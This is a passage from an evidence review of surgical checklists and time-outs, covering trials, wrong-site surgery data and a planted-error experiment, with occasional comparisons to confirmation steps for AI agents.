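Urbach and Dimick argued that a halving of deaths would need unusually strong evidence, because modern hospitals already required most of what the checklist covers and nobody had shown that any single item reduces surgical deaths. They found the evidence consistently weak, since studies of whole populations found no effect on deaths and large effects appeared only after researchers singled out certain patients or hospitals. They also criticised the Norwegian trial for its lack of blinding and for leaving out patients whose teams had not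 followed the checklist. The second criticism is fair but weakens the trial's result only a little, because the unadjusted fall is nearly as large with those patients included.

South Carolina was the clearest example for both sides. Hospitals there could volunteer for a programme that combined the checklist with coaching, team training and support from other hospitals. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that finished it, with no such change in the state's other hospitals. Urbach and Dimick replied that deaths had not fallen measurably statewide, and that hospitals able to finish a demanding programme differ from the rest in many ways. Haynes and Gawande largely accepted this. They did not dispute that the hospitals in such studies may be ones that were ready to improve, but maintained that even motivated teams need a tool to improve with.

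Haynes and Gawande give more weight to the evidence from Scotland, where a national safety programme had introduced the checklist with careful support. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%, with no comparable fall among patients admitted without an operation. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general improvement in Scottish hospitals should have helped both groups. It still can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of everything else the programme did for surgical patients.

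They also objected that the Ontario study looked at hospitals too soon, only three months after they had introduced the checklist, when teams need time to learn. Their other objection was that it included many minor outpatient procedures, such as eye operations, in which hardly anyone dies.

The objection that hospitals need more time to benefit from checklists is weaker than it sounds. In the eight-hospital study, Haynes and colleagues started counting during the first week of use and still found a large benefit. Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they tried longer and shorter periods, and the Ontario children's study covered a year. A hospital may still need several years, as Scotland's may have.

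Urbach and colleagues reported inpatients separately from outpatients. The inpatient death rate went from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative fall of about 8%, which was again within the range of chance. Leaving out outpatients' minor operations therefore doesn't reveal a large benefit.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to count as the treatment. Ontario's government required hospitals to report use of the checklist but did not require formal team training. Nearly all hospitals there ran an educational programme, and they reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 on, although reported use can differ greatly from actual use. Hospitals in South Carolina and Scotland received sustained help. The results could mean that a required checklist does little by itself and that a well-supported programme can do more, or that good hospitals both run such programmes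 and have falling death rates. Urbach and Dimick wanted hospitals to keep the checklist. They thought it helped teams work together and gave nurses a larger role, and that its supporters should claim no more than that.

The Ontario result is probably more relevant to AI agents, because when a company turns on a confirmation step for all its users, many of them will not have asked for it or been trained to use it.

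### Pooling the studies does not settle the dispute

An early meta-analysis, cited by Urbach and colleagues, combined three before-and-after studies and found 43% fewer deaths and 37% fewer complications. A larger one, covering 11 studies and 453,292 patients, found an odds ratio of 0.75 for death (interval 0.62 to 0.92) and 0.73 for complications. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average of 0.75 is not a good prediction for any particular hospital.

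That analysis included new data on almost 45,000 patients from many countries, about 90% of whom had surgery with a checklist. Those patients had half the odds of dying compared with patients who had surgery without one, but just as many complications. A checklist would presumably save lives mainly by preventing complications. It could also help staff treat them sooner, but the results fit at least as well with the idea that hospitals that use checklists are better at rescuing patients in general.

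Qaiser and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and reported that deaths fell in 12 of them and complications in nine out of ten. Counting only the direction of each result gives Ontario's change of 0.06 percentage points the same weight as a halving. Some of the other studies are more informative. A Chilean hospital matched 29,250 pairs of patients from before and after the checklist and found that the death rate fell from 0.82% to 0.65%. A survey of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries found about 29% lower odds of death with a checklist, after adjustment for differences between patients, hospitals and countries. It compared patients treated in the same week, so a trend over time can't explain the result, but selection could, if patients who got a checklist differed from those who didn't in ways the adjustment missed.

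The checklist probably prevents some complications where hospitals put real effort into using it, and it may prevent some deaths. It is very unlikely to halve deaths in well-equipped hospitals. It could plausibly reduce them by 10% or 20%, but none of these studies can confirm or rule out an effect of that size.

### Where a benefit would come from

If the checklist does save lives, the most obvious way is by preventing infections. In the eight-hospital study, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. To achieve this, three hospitals had to start giving the drugs in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. The share of patients with surgical wound infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%, a drop of 2.8 percentage points, while the rate for all complications together fell by 4.0 points.

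Antibiotics cannot fully explain the drop in infections. In the three Norwegian specialties, surgical infections fell by half, from 7.4% to 3.6%, but the share of patients given antibiotics before the incision rose only from 55% to 63%. Even if timely antibiotics halve a patient's risk, this increase would reduce infections by only about 6%. The use of warm-air blankets, which keep the patient's temperature up, also rose only slightly, from 35% to 42%. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues found that checklist use was still associated with fewer infections after they accounted for both measures. Infections also seemed to fall in operations where nobody used the checklist, though the evidence for this was borderline, so something else was probably changing at the same time.

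Better teamwork is another possible explanation, because the introductions and briefing in the time-out may help the team coordinate and prepare. Haynes and Gawande reported that in South Carolina's participating hospitals, communication improved by 12% and coordination by 3%, and that deaths fell more where these improved more. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues found no improvement in general safety culture in Norway, but teams there said they coped better with complex situations. The evidence for better preparation is weaker. Among patients expected to lose a lot of blood, the share with enough intravenous lines in place before surgery rose only from 58% to 63% in the eight hospitals, which could be due to chance.

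The eight-hospital study also provides rough evidence on the step of the time-out that most resembles confirming an agent's goal, which is confirming the patient's identity and the surgical site aloud before the incision. Haynes and colleagues recorded how often each team did this. The table orders the hospitals by how much this changed, and each cell gives the figures before and after the checklist.

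| Hospital | Patient and site confirmed aloud | Antibiotics given on time | Patients with complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% → 98% | 80% → 82% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 1 | 100% → 100% | 98% → 97% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 7 | 99% → 100% | 43% → 92% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 3 | 47% → 90% | 84% → 88% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 6 | 22% → 65% | 25% → 51% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 8 | 16% → 99% | 18% → 78% | 6.1% → 3.6% |
| 5 | 0% → 86% | 30% → 96% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
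| 2 | 10% → 97% | 57% → 77% | 7.8% → 6.3% |

Three hospitals already confirmed the patient and site in practically every operation before the checklist, but their complications still fell by between 27% and 40%. Hospital 2 went from rarely confirming them to nearly always doing so, and its complications fell by only 19%. Complications fell most at hospital 5, where the timely use of antibiotics tripled and most of the improvement was in wound infections. Eight hospitals are too few to prove anything, and some of these differences are chance, but there is no sign that confirmation drove the improvement.

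The results at Hospital 1 are hard to explain. Before the checklist was introduced, the hospital already confirmed the patient and site in all operations and gave antibiotics on time in 98%, and it hardly changed on the other measures. Yet complications fell by 40% and deaths fell from 1.0% to zero. Either the introductions and briefings, which Haynes and colleagues could not measure, were very effective, or much of the fall came from chance or from being in a study.

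Wrong-site errors appear too rare for confirming the plan to explain the fall in deaths at the eight hospitals. The death rate there fell by about 780 deaths per 112,000 operations, but only about one wrong-site error occurs in that many operations. Even if every such error killed the patient and the time-out prevented them all, it would save about one life. Official counts miss some errors, but they would have to miss hundreds for each one recorded before preventing them could explain the fall.

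The fall in deaths is therefore not evidence that confirming a goal works, and it doesn't support a similar step for AI agents, since a user who approves an agent's plan gets no antibiotics and usually has no team to coordinate. Ontario's nearly flat death rate is not evidence against confirmation either, because a time-out that prevented every wrong-site operation in the province would have lowered the rate by less than one in 100,000, far too little for the study to detect.

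## Did time-outs reduce operations on the wrong patient or the wrong side?

Time-outs exist to prevent wrong-site surgery, the surgical error most like an AI agent misreading its goal. The Universal Protocol took effect more than twenty years ago, but nobody has proved that it made this error less common. Wrong-site operations are so rare, and hospitals report them so unevenly, that even a large improvement would be hard to detect.

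### How many cases could the protocol have prevented?

The usual estimate of about one wrong-site operation in 113,000 comes from *Incidence, Patterns, and Prevention of Wrong-Site Surgery* (Kwaan, Studdert and colleagues, 2006), which searched a Massachusetts malpractice insurer's records for 1985 to 2004. The insured hospitals performed 2,826,367 operations in that period. The search found 40 wrong-site cases, and the estimate counts only the 25 that did not involve the spine.

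Medical records were available for 13 of those 25 cases, and the injury was minor and temporary in ten of them. Kwaan and colleagues judged that the Universal Protocol might have prevented eight of the 13, or 62%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 86%.

The Joint Commission disagreed. Richard Croteau, one of its executive directors, reviewed the cases himself and thought the protocol would have prevented all but one if staff had followed every step as intended (*Study: Why are wrong-site surgeries still occurring?*, 2006). He added that staff had missed at least one step in almost all the cases in the Commission's own, much larger database. The Commission's inspectors were finding that 15% to 20% of organisations did not hold time-outs consistently.

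Both judgements are hypothetical, because nearly all these operations took place before the protocol existed. Croteau's standard is also easy to meet, because the protocol tells staff to resolve every discrepancy, and a reviewer who already knows about the mistake can nearly always find a step that somebody should have done better. His figure is best read as an upper limit on what perfect compliance could achieve. Kwaan and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to what a hospital could expect, but 13 cases are too few to say how close.

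### Errors that arise before the time-out

In Relias Media's *Wrong-site surgeries seen as rare, preventable*, Mary Kwaan gave one reason for the lower figure. Many of the first mistakes happened in the clinic, weeks before the operation, when somebody scheduled the patient incorrectly, mislabelled a scan or wrote down the wrong side. By the time of the operation, the documents could agree with one another and still be wrong.

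*Insight into Preventing Wrong-Site Surgery* (2007), from Pennsylvania's patient safety agency, describes a hernia operation in the state that was mistakenly scheduled for the right groin. The patient pointed to the right side, staff marked it, and the consent form named it. At the time-out, everyone in the room agreed to a right-sided repair. The surgeon opened the right groin, found no hernia, looked at the notes of the original examination, and continued on the left. The time-out worked as designed, but the team compared the plan with a consent form that contained the same mistake. Someone could have caught it earlier by comparing the form with the examination notes, which the protocol's first step requires. Croteau's answer and Kwaan's can both be defended in a case like this.

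Some errors can pass every check in the hospital's protocol. *Doing the "Right" Things to Correct Wrong-Site Surgery* (2007), from the same agency, describes a surgeon who removed a patient's thyroid because the biopsy results showed cancer, but the gland turned out to have none. Somebody had apparently switched two patients' results while dictating them, so the operation matched the patient's records.

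The same article describes a woman who was waiting to have a tooth out when a nurse from a neighbouring clinic called a patient's name. The physician and two nurses each identified her by name, and she agreed each time. She consented to the procedure and received a steroid injection in her spine. Staff discovered the mistake only when she remarked afterwards, "All this to have a tooth out." They had said the name for her to confirm instead of asking her to state it.

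Most paperwork errors do not lead to a wrong-site procedure. Taylor and Yonash (2024), in *Risk Factors for Wrong-Site Surgery*, found 1,166 reports of mistakes in schedules or consent forms in Pennsylvania over four years, 69% of which concerned the side of the body. The state's hospitals and surgical centres report about 66 wrong-site procedures a year, or about 260 in four years. Even if all of these began with a paperwork error, staff must have caught more than three-quarters of the reported paperwork errors in time.

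This may explain why mistakes made in the operating room are more common among the errors that reach patients. The Pennsylvania agency examined 155 wrong-site procedures and attributed 25 purely to wrong information and 45 purely to misperception, such as confusing left and right. The other 85 were mixed or unclear. In one case of misperception, staff had marked the correct knee, but the surgeon lifted the other leg, a nurse prepared it, and nobody noticed during the time-out.

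### Errors that the time-out comes too late or too early to catch

An anaesthetist often numbs a limb with an injection near a nerve, called a nerve block, before the surgical team holds its time-out. The time-out then comes too late to prevent an injection on the wrong side. Arnold (2018), in *Update on Wrong-Site Surgery*, counted 779 wrong-site events in Pennsylvania from 2004 to 2017, and just over a quarter were wrong-site nerve blocks. Hospitals can address this by holding a separate time-out before the injection.

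Other errors happen after the team has confirmed the plan. In one Pennsylvania case, a team held its time-out for an operation on the right knee, and the surgeon then put the left leg into the holder. In another, staff marked two sites correctly while the patient lay face up. When they turned the patient over, the marks were hidden, and the surgeon did each procedure on the wrong side.

In spinal surgery, everyone may agree on which vertebra needs treatment, but the surgeon still has to find it after opening the back, and neighbouring vertebrae look alike. An X-ray during the operation is a better check for this mistake than a time-out beforehand.

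For Clarke (2011), in *Quarterly Update*, analysts read 431 descriptions of wrong-site events in Pennsylvania and judged which of 21 precautions might have helped in each. They thought two precautions might each have helped in 72% of cases: the surgeon or anaesthetist checking the documents and the mark with the patient beforehand, and every team member checking their own understanding against the documents during the time-out. Imaging might have helped in 14% of cases, and in nearly all of those it was the main or only precaution that applied.

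These percentages overlap because several precautions could have stopped the same error. They are also subjective, and "might have helped" is an easy standard to meet. But they suggest that a careful time-out could catch a large share of wrong-site errors even though it is the last check, and that an earlier check by the person performing the procedure could catch about as many.

### How often does wrong-site surgery happen now?

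*Wrong-Site Surgery, Retained Surgical Items, and Surgical Fires* (Hempel, Maggard-Gibbons and colleagues, 2015) reviewed research from the decade after the Universal Protocol began. The median estimate was about one wrong-site operation in 100,000. The review found 78 evaluations of ways to prevent wrong-site surgery, retained items or fires, but only five concerned the protocol's effect on wrong-site surgery. It described the support from those five as limited, mainly because a change in something so rare is hard to measure.

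The true rate may be several times higher than the Massachusetts figure, which covers only errors that led to a claim or a report to the insurer. An earlier review, cited in *A standardized marking procedure for ENT operations to prevent wrong-site surgery*, gives a range from 0.09 to 4.5 per 10,000 operations, and the Massachusetts rate is at the bottom of it. Seiden and Barach (2006), in *Wrong-side/wrong-site, wrong-procedure, and wrong-patient adverse events*, estimated 1,300 to 2,700 events a year in the United States, including procedures outside the operating room, while the Joint Commission received reports of 84 in 2005.

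The table's more recent counts come from The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025). "Wrong surgery" includes the wrong site, patient, procedure or implant. The second row, calculated from the same review, shows all other serious events except falls. Falls made up about half the reports in 2024.

| Reports to the Joint Commission | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
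| Wrong surgery | 94 | 118 | 89 | 112 | 127 |
| Other events, without falls | 542 | 607 | 659 | 627 | 672 |

The Joint Commission itself warns against drawing any conclusion about trends from the counts in the first row, because hospitals report these events voluntarily. *Make all surgeries the right ones*, from the US association of operating room nurses (AORN), called 2024 the third year in a row with an increase, although the count had fallen in 2022. Reports of other events also rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2024, so at least part of the increase in wrong surgery could come from hospitals reporting more events of all kinds.

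Counts based on voluntary reports can just as easily hide an improvement. Suppose that 100 wrong-site operations occur in a year and hospitals report 30% of them. A campaign then halves the number of errors and persuades hospitals to report 60% of those that still occur. The count is 30 in both years. The Universal Protocol was both a safety rule and a campaign that drew attention to the problem, so it may well have both reduced errors and increased reporting.

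Future counts will be even harder to compare with these. Jacobs (2026) reports that the Joint Commission changed its framework for serious events in January 2026 to match a national list.

### Pennsylvania's mandatory reports

Pennsylvania requires hospitals and outpatient surgical centres to report wrong-site surgery, so its figures should be more complete. *Wrong-Site Surgery* (Taylor, Quesenberry and Yonash, 2026) reports 664 events at 237 facilities from 2015 to 2024. *Wrong-Site Surgery in Pennsylvania During 2015–2019* (Yonash and Taylor, 2020) reports 368 in the first five of those years. That leaves roughly 296 for the second five, a fall of about 20%, while the Joint Commission's numbers rose.

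The fall is larger than chance alone would normally produce, but it doesn't establish that surgery became safer. The second period includes the pandemic, when hospitals postponed many operations, and the two studies may not have classified every case the same way. The counts also depend on staff recognising an error and deciding to report it, even where the law requires reporting.

Pennsylvania's records also can't show how the number of reports changed when the protocol took effect, because the state had begun collecting them only a month earlier, in June 2004. The state's safety agency wrote in June 2007 that reports had not fallen since 2004, but in December it wrote that they had. By 2011, Clarke was describing a "mysterious two-year cycle" in the numbers.

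### Did skipped time-outs cause the errors?

Missing or incomplete time-outs were among the leading contributors to wrong surgery in the Joint Commission's 2024 review, making up 10% of all contributing factors. That is a share of the 1,520 factors the reviewers identified, not of the 127 cases, which had about 12 factors each. It amounts to about 150 time-out factors, more than the number of cases, so some cases must have had more than one.

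PSQH's *Preventing Wrong-Site Surgery in Minnesota* (2012) reports that staff completed a time-out in only 51% of Minnesota's wrong-site cases in 2007. Staff had failed to follow a policy or protocol in 84% of a later set of closed malpractice claims summarised by the Joint Commission.

These figures would be strong evidence for time-outs if researchers also knew how often staff skipped them when nothing went wrong. If Minnesota's hospitals held a time-out before 90% of all procedures, those without one would have gone wrong almost nine times as often as those with one. If hospitals held one before only 51% of all procedures, there would be no difference. The Minnesota figures don't include how often hospitals held time-outs across all procedures.

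Even a ninefold difference would not all be due to the time-out. About 45% of Minnesota's cases occurred outside the operating room, for example in radiology, where time-outs were much less common and other safeguards may have been weaker too. The same problem makes completed checklists look more effective than they are. The high share of skipped time-outs makes it plausible that more consistent use would prevent errors, but doesn't show how many.

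### How large would a study have to be?

Suppose that one operation in 100,000 is done on the wrong patient or the wrong side without time-outs, and that time-outs halve this rate. In a study with a million operations in each group, we would expect 10 errors without time-outs and 5 with them. But chance could easily produce from 4 to 17 errors in the first group and from 1 to 10 in the second. The group with time-outs might have as many errors as the group without, or even more.

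Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For rare events, the number of operations needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates without and with time-outs, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ at 0.00001 and p₂ at 0.000005, the formula gives 7.84 × 600,000, or about 4.7 million operations in each group. On average, that many operations would produce about 47 errors without time-outs and 24 with them.

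The answer depends heavily on the starting rate and the size of the effect, as these results from the same formula show.

| Error rate without time-outs | Time-outs prevent a quarter | Time-outs prevent half | Time-outs prevent nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 22 million | 4.7 million | 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 million | 470,000 | 110,000 |

Kwaan and colleagues needed about two decades of insurance records to cover 2.8 million operations. The 101 hospitals in the Ontario checklist study performed about 109,000 operations in three months, so they would need nearly 11 years without time-outs and another 11 with them to detect a halving of these errors. Scans, records and reporting habits would also change over that time. The formula also assumes that researchers find every error and that operations are independent of one another, so in practice a study would need to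 be larger still.

A single state reports too few wrong-site procedures to reveal a modest effect. Minnesota began a campaign for better time-outs in 2011, and its reported wrong-site procedures fell from 31 in 2010 to 24 in 2011. The 23% reduction that PSQH reports is a difference of seven procedures, which is well within the range of chance.

### What the missing proof means

The lack of a proven reduction is therefore weak evidence against time-outs, because wrong-site surgery could have halved without anyone being able to demonstrate it. The flat or rising counts do not show that the protocol failed, but nobody has measured a success either.

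The evidence gives less support to the hope that requiring time-outs would nearly eliminate these errors. In *Getting surgery right*, Clarke, Johnston and Finley (2007) counted 174 procedures in Pennsylvania that teams had started on the wrong patient or site, or with the wrong operation, in the 30 months after reporting began. That is about 70 a year, compared with 66 a year in 2015–2024. The studies may have counted somewhat different events, and the number of procedures may have changed. But if hospitals had nearly eliminated these errors as they got used to the protocol, reports should have fallen much further, unless reporting improved enormously at the same time.

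Clarke and colleagues also examined 253 near misses, in which somebody caught the error before the procedure started. Common sources of the correction were the patient (57 reports), checks of the consent form (43) and circulating nurses (30). Many of these catches would have come before the time-out, since patients are usually asleep by then. Time-outs do sometimes catch errors, as in a 2011 case where a team noticed during the time-out that staff had prepared the wrong leg, took down the drapes and started again on the correct one.

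In 31 of the reports that Clarke and colleagues examined, however, a formal time-out failed to prevent the error. We can't calculate a failure rate from that number because nobody knows how many wrong plans reached a time-out or how many of those the team corrected without filing a report. Researchers can estimate the rate by planting errors and counting how many the team notices, which takes dozens of operations instead of millions. Misread goals are much easier to study than wrong-site surgery. If an AI agent misreads the goal in one of every five coding sessions, a trial with about 200 sessions in each group could detect a halving of that rate.

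## When an error is read out in a time-out, does the team notice it?

Surgical teams challenged only about half of the errors they heard in time-outs, in what seems to be the only experiment on this question in real operations. Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment in a children's surgery department in Mainz, Germany, and reported it in *The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery*. Over 16 months, during which the department performed 1,800 operations, two senior surgeons read out one deliberate error in each of 120 randomly chosen time-outs. They kept the share below one in ten to avoid raising suspicion. The parents had consented, but the teams did not know about the study.

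### How the surgeons planted the errors

In this department, the surgeon leads the time-out, reading the child's details from the consent form and mentioning any allergies. The anaesthetist speaks next, then the nurses, and finally the surgeon asks whether everyone agrees.

For each selected operation, the surgeon misstated an item assigned by a random list. The errors were plausible. A wrong name was an ordinary name, and a wrong operation was one on the same part of the body, such as moving an undescended testicle instead of repairing a hernia in the groin. A wrong age was within 50% of the true one, so a 10-year-old could be given any age from 5 to 15. The other errors were swapping left and right, changing the child's sex, inventing an allergy and leaving out a real one.

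An error counted as detected if somebody objected aloud before the doctors had finished their part. If nobody did, the surgeon pretended to remember the correct detail and announced it, because the ethics committee did not want any error to remain uncorrected after the time-out.

The teams completed every item in all 120 time-outs, but they challenged the error in 65, or 54%. Muensterer and colleagues had expected more than 90%. The standard error of the 54% figure is √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 120), or about 4.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 63%, so chance can't explain the gap. Nobody objected to a correct item, so every objection was worth stopping for.

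### Which errors the teams caught, and who spoke up

| What the surgeon got wrong | Errors planted | Errors challenged | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 30 | 23 | 77% | 58–90% |
| Name | 15 | 10 | 67% | 38–88% |
| Site or side | 15 | 9 | 60% | 32–84% |
| Allergy | 14 | 7 | 50% | 23–77% |
| Operation | 16 | 7 | 44% | 20–70% |
| Age | 30 | 9 | 30% | 15–49% |

Half of these errors were about the patient's sex or age, and saying "girl" instead of "boy" will rarely change how the surgeon operates. Including them hardly lowered the overall share of errors that the teams challenged, because they challenged 32 of these 60 (53%) and 33 of the 60 more dangerous ones (55%). For patient, site and procedure, the three items that the Universal Protocol requires, they challenged 26 of 46 errors (57%).

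Whether teams noticed an error seems to have depended on how obvious it was, not on how much harm it could do. Anyone in the room is likely to know whether the patient is a boy or a girl, but few people can tell a ten-year-old from an eight-year-old by looking. The 44% for a wrong operation is based on only 16 cases, but it is the most worrying figure for anyone designing a similar check for AI agents. A misread goal usually resembles the intended one, as deleting old records resembles archiving them.

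Anaesthetists made 64% of the reports, nurses 28%, trainee surgeons 6% and medical students 1%. These are shares of reported errors, so they don't show how often each group noticed an error. A trainee who was about to object when the anaesthetist spoke first would not appear in the figures.

Anaesthetists had several advantages. They need the child's age, weight and allergies to choose drugs and doses, so they had reason to know these details already. They do not work for the surgeon. Like the nurses, they also had lines to say in the time-out, while trainees and students mostly listened. Muensterer and colleagues suggest giving everyone in the room an active part for this reason, but did not test whether it helps.

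### Did people fail to notice, or fail to speak?

Muensterer and colleagues did not interview the teams afterwards, so we don't know how many of the 55 unchallenged errors someone noticed but didn't mention. Some people were probably not paying attention. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* (2020) reports that at least one team member was visibly distracted in 10.2% of time-outs at another hospital, although most time-outs took less than a minute. Visible distraction is too rare to explain a miss rate of 46%, especially when the rest of the team is still listening. But an observer can't tell whether someone standing still and facing the surgeon is checking what they hear.

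Teams may therefore miss errors more because they listen passively than because they are distracted. The surgeon announces the answer and the others only have to accept it, like the dental patient in Pennsylvania who agreed three times to somebody else's name. If the others had to state the side before hearing it, they would need to recall it or look it up.

Others may have noticed the error and kept quiet because the speaker was a senior surgeon. *Do Residents and Nurses Communicate Safety Relevant Concerns?* describes a German simulation that measured noticing and speaking separately. In it, 59 doctors and 18 nurses helped a senior anaesthetist they knew with a simulated emergency. The researchers had secretly told the anaesthetist to break safety rules and order two potentially fatal drug doses. When only speaking up could prevent the harm, participants recognised the danger in 66% of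 situations but challenged the anaesthetist in 28%, so they usually kept quiet about dangers they had recognised. Only 40% of the challenges were clear and led to a discussion. The rest were hints or objections that the participant soon dropped.

When asked why they had kept quiet, participants blamed the senior doctor's authority in only 12% of cases and had no answer in 37%. Rank may have had a larger effect than these answers suggest, because people may defer to a superior without realising it or may not want to admit it.

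A surgeon's manner can greatly affect whether trainees question a mistaken order. In the randomised trial *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students assisted at a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. They had just learned to seal tissue by burning it before cutting. The surgeon told one group that their opinions were important, and told the other to do as they were told and save their questions for next time. During the operation, the surgeon told everyone to cut without burning. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the order and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

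Other attempts to reduce the effect of rank have been less successful. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered trainee anaesthetists to give blood to a simulated patient who had refused all transfusions on religious grounds. Most obeyed, and most did not question the order even in a team set up to be less hierarchical. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) found no clear benefit from a workshop on speaking up. The students only had to defend a rule they had learned that day, which was easier than opposing a supervisor who was trying to save a life, as the trainees had to. Objecting in a routine time-out is probably closer to the students' situation, so a surgeon who invites objections may well get more of them.

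Junior staff sometimes prevent a serious mistake. AORN's *Confront Difficult Conversations Head On* (2019) describes a medical student who asked the team to check again because he believed the operation should be on the other side. He was right, and the team avoided a wrong-side operation.

Finally, some listeners may have taken the error for a slip of the tongue. If a surgeon who has just examined a boy says "she", or gives his age as eight instead of nine, correcting the mistake can seem pointless. The same surgeons always corrected themselves when nobody objected, so over 16 months some staff could have learned to wait.

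Some of the staff in Mainz may have noticed the error but been afraid to correct a superior. That fear should not carry over to AI agents, because a user outranks the agent and risks nothing by correcting it. But a user could be just as inattentive as a nurse, or agree just as passively.

### Is 54% too low or too high?

The experiment probably made the teams look worse than they were, because the surgeon corrected the error before the nurses' part and before the final question about whether everyone agreed. This removed the teams' last chances to object. But to reach the 90% originally expected, the teams would have had to use those chances to catch 43 of the 55 errors they had missed.

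The 54% figure is also an underestimate of how many errors the teams noticed, because somebody noticed some of the other errors but let them pass. It is still the right figure for the share of errors that the time-out itself would have stopped. Some of the people who stayed silent might have spoken up later, for instance if the surgeon had moved to the wrong side of the table.

Other features of the study probably made the teams look better. The two surgeons running it led all 120 time-outs and never skipped an item. In ordinary practice, teams skip items, and they are less likely to catch an error in an item that nobody reads out. If a team read out the relevant item in only 80% of time-outs, and caught 54% of the errors in those and none in the rest, it would catch 43% overall.

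It is unclear whether planted errors are easier or harder to catch than real ones. In Mainz only the surgeon's words were wrong, so anyone who looked at the consent form, the mark on the skin or the scans could have found the contradiction. A real mistake is harder to catch if the documents all repeat it, as in the Pennsylvania hernia case, but easier if staff have already prepared the wrong leg, because the team has another visible clue. A surgeon could also notice a real mistake while reading from the form, but could not count as a checker in this experiment.

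All the errors came from two surgeons at one hospital, during planned operations on children. The confidence interval accounts for chance within that setting, not for differences between hospitals. A detection rate of 40% or 70% elsewhere would not be surprising, but one above 90% would.

### Planted errors in simulated care

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in real operations, but several simulations have used planted errors. The closest is *Simulation as a toolkit* (Campbell, Poost-Foroosh and colleagues, 2016), which staged ten emergencies in an operating room in Toronto. A simulated patient was bleeding after a kidney transplant and needed blood. Before the transfusion, a nurse read aloud to the anaesthetist the patient number on the blood product, which did not match the patient's. The team missed the mismatch in five of the ten scenarios.

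Ten scenarios are too few to give a reliable rate, and an emergency leaves less time to think than a planned operation. But the staff were experienced and had been trained on the hospital's new transfusion policy within the previous four months. The drapes covered the patient's wristband, which was the best available record, and most teams relied on paperwork instead of uncovering it. They read the number aloud without checking it against the wristband.

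In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), hospital staff prepared and gave a simulated dose of an opioid. 60% noticed that the name on the wristband differed from the name in the electronic record, and 55% found a documented allergy. The Mainz figures were similar, at 67% for names and 50% for allergies, although the tasks were different.

Teams did much better in *Evaluation of the Pediatric Regional Anesthesia Time‐Out Checklist* (Clebone, Duggar and colleagues, 2025). Eleven pairs of anaesthetists each worked through 12 short scenarios in which they prepared to numb part of a child's body with an injection. Four of the 12 included a reason not to give the injection, such as a low platelet count, which makes bleeding near the spine more likely. Before the pairs learned to use a new checklist, they wrongly gave the injection in 3 of 22 such scenarios. Afterwards they did so in none of 22, a difference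 that could be due to chance.

Even without the checklist, these pairs usually avoided the mistake. They were on camera, each had a card with the relevant facts, and they had been told not to proceed if they found a serious safety problem. They also had to decide for themselves whether to proceed, while the teams in Mainz only had to let the surgeon continue. The errors concerned medical judgement, which anaesthetists exercise all day, rather than a wrong name or side. Any of these differences could explain the better result, so the study is weak evidence that a checklist improves detection, though it suggests that detection need not be as low as 54%.

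### How much does each extra listener add?

A team that catches 54% of errors may consist of people who each catch far fewer. Suppose that five people listen to the surgeon and each has the same chance p of noticing and reporting an error, regardless of what the others do. The team misses the error only if all five miss it, so:

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.54

This gives a p of about 14%. With ten such listeners, the team would catch about 79% of errors.

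But listeners are not independent. They hear the same voice, in the same hurry, and an error that is hard for one to notice is usually hard for the rest. The results by type of error show this. The same calculation gives each listener about a 25% chance of noticing a wrong sex, but only 7% for a wrong age. Listeners also influence one another. Each may assume that somebody else is checking, or take the others' silence as a sign that all is well.

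If all five noticed the same errors, each would have a detection rate of 54%. If they were equally good listeners, each person's rate would therefore probably be between 14% and 54%. But they were not equally good. Anaesthetists alone reported about 42 of the 120 errors, or 35%.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a trial in which 82 nurses prepared and gave simulated drug doses containing planted errors, sometimes with one nurse checking and sometimes with two checking separately. The last column below shows how two nurses would have performed if they had missed errors independently and the second had been as good at catching them as the first.

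| Nurses | One checker | Two checkers | Two checkers, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

The second nurse provided about half the benefit expected if the two checks were independent, and added about five minutes per set of drugs. Less experienced nurses gained nothing from the second check. They found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, apparently because they relied on the second nurse to catch what they missed. Even these nurses checked separately, whereas everyone in a time-out hears the same announcement.

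An AI agent's user normally checks alone, so nobody else can catch what the user misses, but the user also isn't tempted to leave the checking to others. The 54% from Mainz is a team's result and could greatly overstate what one listener would catch. But the user knows what they wanted, while a nurse may know the planned operation only from the documents. We can't tell from the surgical figures which difference matters more, so users' detection rate needs a separate test, such as showing planted dangerous commands to software testers.

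## Does the time-out turn into box-ticking, and can that be reversed?

The teams in Mainz heard every item in all 120 time-outs and still let almost half of the errors pass. In ordinary operations, teams often leave items out, and staff often record those items as done anyway. A team can also keep saying the words but stop checking, which is known as ritualisation. The completed form looks the same in both cases, but the two problems need different remedies.

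### Records overstate what teams do

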